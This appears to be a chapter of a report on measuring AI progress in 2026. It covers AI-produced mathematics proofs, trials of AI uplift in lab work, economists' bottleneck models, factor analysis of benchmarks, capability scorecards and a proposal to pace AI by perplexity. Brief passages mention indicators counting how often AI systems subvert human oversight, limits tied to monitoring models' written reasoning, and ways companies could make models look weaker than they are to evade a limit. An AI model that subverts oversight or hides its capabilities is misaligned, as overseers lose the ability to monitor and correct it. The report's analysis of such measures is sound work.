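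About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and says that results without Lean proofs may contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that a sign error invalidated the argument in one and affected two related papers, and that OpenAI revised 14 others. Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the true share with errors could be higher because specialists had hardly begun to read the manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

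As of late November, the release consisted of machine-checked theorems and unreviewed claims. Its effect on later research is uncertain. Michael Douglas of Harvard said it began a new era for mathematics, but Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop.

There is better evidence that earlier results influenced other work. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the unit-distance disproof has already inspired further work. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution from before August 2026 and says that mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems within days. OpenAI also gave no success rate for the ten advances, which it announced on 1 August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI admitted to failures on other major problems but did not say how many.

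### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether their solutions always remain smooth, which is one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. In September OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The institute's official problem statement allows such a force, so the result may qualify for the prize, but it doesn't settle whether solutions always remain smooth without one.

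OpenAI chose the problem partly because people there believed that Anthropic had solved a Millennium Problem. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that they got this idea from a cryptic post by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. On 1 September OpenAI set a powerful model to work on a group of problems, using millions of dollars' worth of computing. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to write it in Lean and verify it. The number of other problems it failed on in that effort is not public.

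Priority is also disputed. On the day of the announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers on the breakdown of related fluid equations under a smooth force. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) traces their work to a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Infobae, Alpöge and Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. If the allegation is true, the result is weaker evidence of what a model can discover on its own, even if the proof is correct.

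OpenAI wrote the full result in Lean, which is good evidence that the proof is valid. A decision on the prize will take longer because the Clay Institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In late November, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* still described the Poincaré conjecture as the only Millennium Problem solved.

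### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof, in 17 million lines of Lean code, of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it with Claude. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that Anthropic had not yet released the model he used.

Lean can confirm that an argument proves a formal statement, but not that the statement correctly expresses the famous problem. Here the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, where experts had vetted it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), written by volunteers and published a day after the proof, reports that dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several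 separately written checkers accepted the proof. The communities declared full confidence in it. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that Sutherland ran his own verification and found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Computers have therefore checked the proof about as thoroughly as they can, but people do not yet understand it. A machine-written version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge considered it unreadable. He admits he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has posted a draft explanation of the methods. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, as expected under its rules.

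Alpöge chose the problem, which he had wanted to solve since his youth, and steered Claude towards an approach modelled on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof depends on a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced the tool with a series of transformations, and by his account Claude determined how many were needed. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and writes that it "far outpaced me" near the end. Alpöge has not disclosed his prompts or how much computation he used, so others cannot judge how far a less expert user would have got.

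The proof has consequences even before anyone understands it. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that mathematicians had proved many results by assuming the hypothesis is true, and a valid proof confirms them all. The verified code also covers a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, but not every broader form of the conjecture.

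### Tests outside mathematics

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and the authors may have favoured approaches like their own. Still, the results fit the pattern inside AI laboratories, where agents write code more reliably than they judge what is worth finding out.

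*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether LLMs help novices with physical laboratory work. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with LLMs or with the internet alone on tasks that together model a virology procedure. In the LLM group, 5.2% completed the core procedure, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference easily explained by chance. The LLM group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, just short of statistical significance.

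These percentages correspond to only four and five people who finished, so the trial could have missed a large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, it would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as it had. Combining the tasks, the investigators estimated that LLMs multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The participants also used models from mid-2025, so the trial didn't measure how much the models of late 2026 would help.

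In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude worked from unpublished knowledge that people had gained in the lab. Its help could still have been valuable, but it would not have made the discovery independently. The public accounts do not establish how much Claude contributed.

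### More papers and more progress

Even genuine discoveries by AI would not show that science as a whole is moving faster. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the number of scientific papers has grown enormously over the past century, while the available measures of progress have stayed flat or fallen. They think progress is limited by the attention and understanding researchers can give to papers, rather than by how many papers are produced. AI could make this worse by adding papers faster than people can absorb them. It could also help scientists extend a flawed theory instead of replacing it, much as astronomers once kept adding circles to a model with the Earth at its centre.

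Measures of scientific progress are disputed. One study found that papers have become less likely to displace the work they build on, but critics attribute this finding to a data-handling error. In a reply to a reader on AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan say they find the study's defence broadly convincing but consider the finding preliminary, so they use it as one of five lines of evidence.

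Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences for a study in *Nature*. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI research covered a range of topics about 5% narrower, and the papers that followed up on it engaged less with one another. This is probably because AI works best where data is already plentiful, which draws researchers to established questions. Ambitious and well-funded scientists may also be more likely to adopt AI, so the threefold difference doesn't show how much AI increased their output. Most of the papers also predate capable LLMs. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) studied LLMs specifically in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*. They found that researchers posted at least a third more preprints after they apparently began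 writing with an LLM, and that polished prose had become a less reliable sign of a good paper.

OpenAI's release illustrates the strain on referees' attention. The company says an average result took the equivalent of three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. A referee who spent 20 hours on each of the 722 manuscripts would need about 14,400 hours, or seven years of full-time work, to read them all. Referees don't need to check correctness where a formal Lean proof exists, but someone still has to decide whether a theorem matters and explain its ideas to others.

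### The economists' dispute over bottlenecks

Economists disagree about whether faster discovery would raise living standards soon. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total productivity by at most 0.55% over ten years. He left out changes to the process of science because he thought large advances of that kind unlikely within the decade, so his estimate is not evidence against them. Charles Jones instead offered a thought experiment, not a forecast, in which AI generates ideas and growth reaches perhaps 10% a year.

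Jones's more recent work is closer to Acemoglu's view. He treats tasks as dependent on one another, so the slowest ones limit total output. If AI did all cognitive work for free, and that work makes up about a third of the economy, output would rise by only 50%. This is Amdahl's law again, since 1/(1 − ⅓) = 1.5. In a model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, output is just 4% above its normal path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40.

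Agrawal and colleagues, who report both sides of this dispute, describe scientific productivity as a product:

ω = α × β × γ × δ

The four factors are productivity in generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing. This form can overstate AI's contribution. If AI makes design ten times as productive, ω rises tenfold even if testing has not improved, but in a laboratory the extra designs might just wait to be tested. Suppose a drug takes three years to design and seven to test. Instant design would cut the total from ten years to seven, a 1.4-fold speed-up. But better designs could help more than faster ones. If two candidates in ten passed their trials instead of one, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs. Whether AI gets around the bottleneck in testing therefore depends largely on how well it predicts which candidates will work.

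### Mathematics as a leading indicator

A formal proof contains everything needed to check it, so any computer with enough memory can repeat the check and get the same answer. This is why volunteers could verify 17 million lines in a day. Researchers running an experiment have to wait for cells to grow or patients to respond, and someone must often repeat the work before others trust the result. If the repeat fails, the original claim may be false or the second laboratory may have made a mistake. The wet-laboratory trial ran for a summer, and by the time its results came out, newer models had replaced the ones it tested.

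Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning because results can be checked quickly, whereas no laboratory could run thousands of clinical trials to train a model. Mathematics may therefore be ahead for a reason that will persist as models improve.

Results in mathematics are a good early sign for fields in which a computer can easily test a proposal, such as algorithm design. They are a much weaker sign of when biology or medicine will speed up. AI research is an intermediate case. Kahn reports a common inference that a system able to prove the Riemann Hypothesis could probably improve AI models substantially. Computers can run the experiments, but large training runs take months, and somebody has to choose which ones are worth running. Even within mathematics, Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel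 Litt, who says discovering the right lemma, an intermediate statement on the way to a theorem, is often much harder than proving it.

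## How many dimensions progress has: factor analysis and scorecards

AI's results in mathematics improved quickly in 2026, but there was much less evidence of gains in laboratory work. If abilities improve at different rates, a single index such as the ECI could hide a slowdown in one field behind gains in another. Researchers have estimated how much a single number leaves out by looking for patterns in benchmark scores.

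### How principal component analysis works

The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces many correlated scores with a few weighted sums. The table shows invented scores for four models on two tests.

| Model | Coding test | Image test | Average | Coding minus images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 30 | 26 | −8 |
| B | 54 | 30 | 42 | +24 |
| C | 46 | 70 | 58 | −24 |
| D | 78 | 70 | 74 | +8 |

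PCA usually starts by rescaling the tests so that their scores are equally spread out, as they already are here. It then finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of scores that varies most across the models. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. For two positively correlated tests, the components are always the average and the difference. The correlation here is r = 0.6, so the average accounts for (1 + r)/2, or 80%, of the variance and the difference for 20%. Someone who saw only the averages would rank C above B and not know that B is better at coding.

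With K tests that all correlate equally, the first component's share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If every pair of ten tests had a correlation of 0.5, the first component would explain 55% of the variance. Unrelated tests also produce a fairly large first component by chance, particularly when there are few models. To check for this, researchers also run PCA on random or shuffled scores, and keep only the components of the real scores that are larger than those from the random or shuffled ones.

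### One large component and some small ones

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied PCA to the scores of openly available models on standard tests. One component explained about 80% of the variance, and three explained about 97%. Within a family of models, the main component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so they could use small models to predict the scores of larger ones.

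Most of those tests are now saturated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* repeats the analysis with benchmarks created since 2023. The largest component accounts for about half the variance and has positive weights on all the benchmarks, so it works as a measure of general capability. The second is only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are good at operating computers and doing office tasks but weak at video and the hardest mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all Claude models and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". The remaining components are no larger than chance would produce.

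A single number may miss less than half of what matters, because much of the variation it leaves unexplained may be noise. Ho and colleagues checked how well the single ability behind the ECI reproduced actual scores. It explained an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. They had used the same data to estimate the abilities, so predictions for a new benchmark would probably be worse.

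### How the choice of models and tests shapes the answer

Other estimates of the general component's share vary widely. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% for 19 models on five tests. He cites an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac that found 66% for 591 models. In people, the equivalent component, which psychologists call g, typically accounts for 40–60%.

Part of the reason is that newer models are better than old ones at nearly everything. If model A in the table were several years old and D were new, comparing only models of similar age would leave B and C, which the two tests rank in opposite orders. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between those in different fields, but notes that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. When Krakauer removed the linear trend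 over time from each test, the general component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so models of similar age still tend to do well or badly on all five tests together.

Krakauer also argues that generality peaked and then declined. The general component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those from the following six months, a drop he attributes to laboratories specialising. But each group contained only seven models. The average score also rose from 59% to 80%, and tests correlate less when many scores are near the maximum. The second component was no larger than chance would produce in either group.

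He finds further evidence of specialisation in what remains of the scores after he subtracts the general component. These remainders had an average correlation of −0.24, and he concludes that models trade off one ability against another. But the subtraction alone would produce nearly the same result. If you subtract each model's average from its scores, the remainders must add up to zero. With five equally weighted tests whose remainders vary equally, the average correlation is therefore −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, even if there is no trade-off between abilities. However, competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science after the subtraction, as did simple arithmetic problems with short programming tasks. These two correlations are better evidence of smaller clusters of ability.

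The choice of tests matters just as much. The general component accounts for 93% of the variance in Krakauer's analysis with four tests, 90% with five and 62% with six. The sixth test, a harder version of MMLU, had almost no correlation with the programming test. Only nine models had taken all six tests, so the difference may partly reflect which models were included.

Such an analysis also weights every benchmark, even if nobody chose the weights. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on their scale, even though the questions would be the same.

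*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* puts human test-takers on the same scale as AI models. Because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, no single order of difficulty fits both groups, so the paper tries four axes of skill instead of one.

### Why scores rise together

Epoch AI's article offers two explanations for the large general component. Models might have one underlying ability, so anything that improves it helps with every task. Or the abilities might be separate, with developers improving all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI takes the existence of Claudiness as slight evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic's work on coding agents had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

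The explanations imply different kinds of slowdown. If there is one underlying ability, a discovery that improves it would raise scores even in fields where nobody had collected training data. If the abilities are separate, a developer has to pay for progress in each field, and a tighter budget would probably stop progress first in the fields where customers pay least. Scores in different fields would then diverge, and the ECI would summarize them less well.

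PCA can only find patterns in the data it is given, which in all these studies are test scores. Even if one component explained all the variance in those scores, firms' use of AI and AI's contribution to science might not rise with it. Adding measures of these to the data would be difficult, because a firm may use several models at once and a discovery may depend on the scientist as much as on the model.

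### Scorecards with several indicators

A scorecard reports several abilities separately. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. They cover nine areas: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. Experts use test results and their own judgement to rate AI in each area on a five-level scale, where level 5 is equivalent to human ability. They rated the systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 in every area. The levels are so broad that an area could stay at level 3 for years while models improved a great deal, so an unchanged level is weak evidence of a slowdown.

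In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition of AGI that gives AI systems a total score. According to Krakauer, they define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score it in ten domains worth 10 points each, drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence and ranging from general knowledge and mathematics to memory, vision and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics, but both models got zero for storing new long-term memories.

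Weighting the domains equally and adding them together are both choices. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give both models 0%, because both score zero in one domain. It would therefore show no progress between the two models, while the total shows rapid progress. An employer might care about either result, since a model that can't remember last week's work may still be an excellent mathematician but would make a poor replacement for a colleague. The domains also come from research on how abilities vary among people, and abilities may group differently in AI models.

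Researchers have proposed other sets of indicators for the automation of AI R&D. The indicators include the share of research spending that goes to compute and other capital rather than staff, how researchers divide their time, and how often AI systems subvert human oversight. These sets come closer to measuring deployment than the other two schemes do, but they cover only deployment inside AI companies.

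| Scheme | What it covers | How it is scored | Overall number | What an update requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD indicators | Nine areas, including robotics | Five levels each | None | A new review by experts |
| AGI definition | Ten cognitive domains | Up to 10 points each | Total out of 100 | Running the tests on a new model |
| R&D automation indicators | Use of AI in AI research and its effects | Money, time and incidents, in their own units | None | New data from companies |

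None of the three schemes measures ordinary firms' use of AI or AI's contribution to science in general. The R&D indicators could change from month to month, but outsiders would see this only as often as companies reported it. The OECD's levels were more than six months old when they came out.

### The proposal to pace AI by perplexity

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories track progress with perplexity, a much older measure. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he asks developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until they are better able to monitor AI. Kahn describes the post as partly a response to the news about the Riemann Hypothesis.

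Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen in training. If the model gives the i-th token a probability pᵢ just before reading it, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and perplexity is e raised to that power. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, its log-perplexity is 0.92 and its perplexity is 2.5. This is as uncertain, on average, as choosing among two and a half equally likely options. Log-perplexity is the same quantity as the loss in the scaling laws.

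OpenAI has published its figures for perplexity, a metric it had used internally for years. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of the company's own code.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Abilities that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
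| An internal model | about 0.76 | Major results on open mathematics problems |
| Not yet reached | 0.68–0.70 | Unknown |

Perplexity saturates more slowly than a benchmark because any improvement in prediction lowers it a little. Few benchmarks are useful for comparing GPT-3.5 with the models of late 2026, but all these models can predict the same text. Perplexity also reflects better methods, not just extra compute. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a much better basis for pacing than compute alone.

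Perplexity's greatest weakness as a measure of progress is that it covers only pre-training. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same perplexity, although they came out almost three years apart. Yet GPT-5, which preceded GPT-5.2, scored 24 points above GPT-4 on the ECI. Anyone relying on perplexity would have reported that OpenAI's progress had stopped while its models were improving quickly through RL and longer reasoning.

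Perplexity gave the opposite impression in 2026, falling steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards while the ECI kept rising at about its earlier rate. OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. Over these years, then, the two measures show progress speeding up at different times.

Some of the flat stretch may be a measurement error. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not be adjusted for the change. Suppose a model's total uncertainty about a passage is 225 units. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and another splits it into 225, the model's log-perplexity (uncertainty per token) is 0.90 with the first and 1.00 with the second. Measuring uncertainty per byte would avoid the problem, and Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI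 at Microsoft, suggested it for comparing companies. He also reported that Microsoft's MAI-2 scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison is fair because Microsoft used OpenAI's tokenizer and test text, but other companies do not have access to the text.

The score also depends on which text is used. A model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's code better, even if it has not improved at biology or law. A good score also doesn't make a model truthful, an objection that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* attributes to researchers at Google DeepMind.

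The size of a step is hard to interpret because nobody knows the floor, the lowest possible log-perplexity on this text. If the floor is 0.30, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes 17% of the error that training can remove. If the floor is 0.60, the same fall removes half. With the compute exponent of 0.05 used earlier, the step would take about 46 times as much effective compute if the floor is 0.30 and about a million times as much if it is 0.60. Developers who agreed on a limit of 0.68 would not know how much further progress they were allowing.

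The link between perplexity and particular abilities is also uncertain. Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. thezvi asks how much of the relationship reflects everything improving over time, which also inflates correlations between benchmarks. The published figures cover too few models, all from one company, to distinguish a direct link from a shared trend over time.

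Pachocki suggested that crossing a limit could require a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning, but he did not propose a first limit or a date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays Reuters' observation that the proposal does not specify what the safety milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it.

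A binding limit on how low perplexity may go would also give companies a reason to make their models look worse than they are, the opposite of their incentive on ordinary benchmarks. A company could leave code resembling the test text out of pre-training and teach the model to program afterwards. It could also obey the limit honestly and spend its compute on RL and inference instead.
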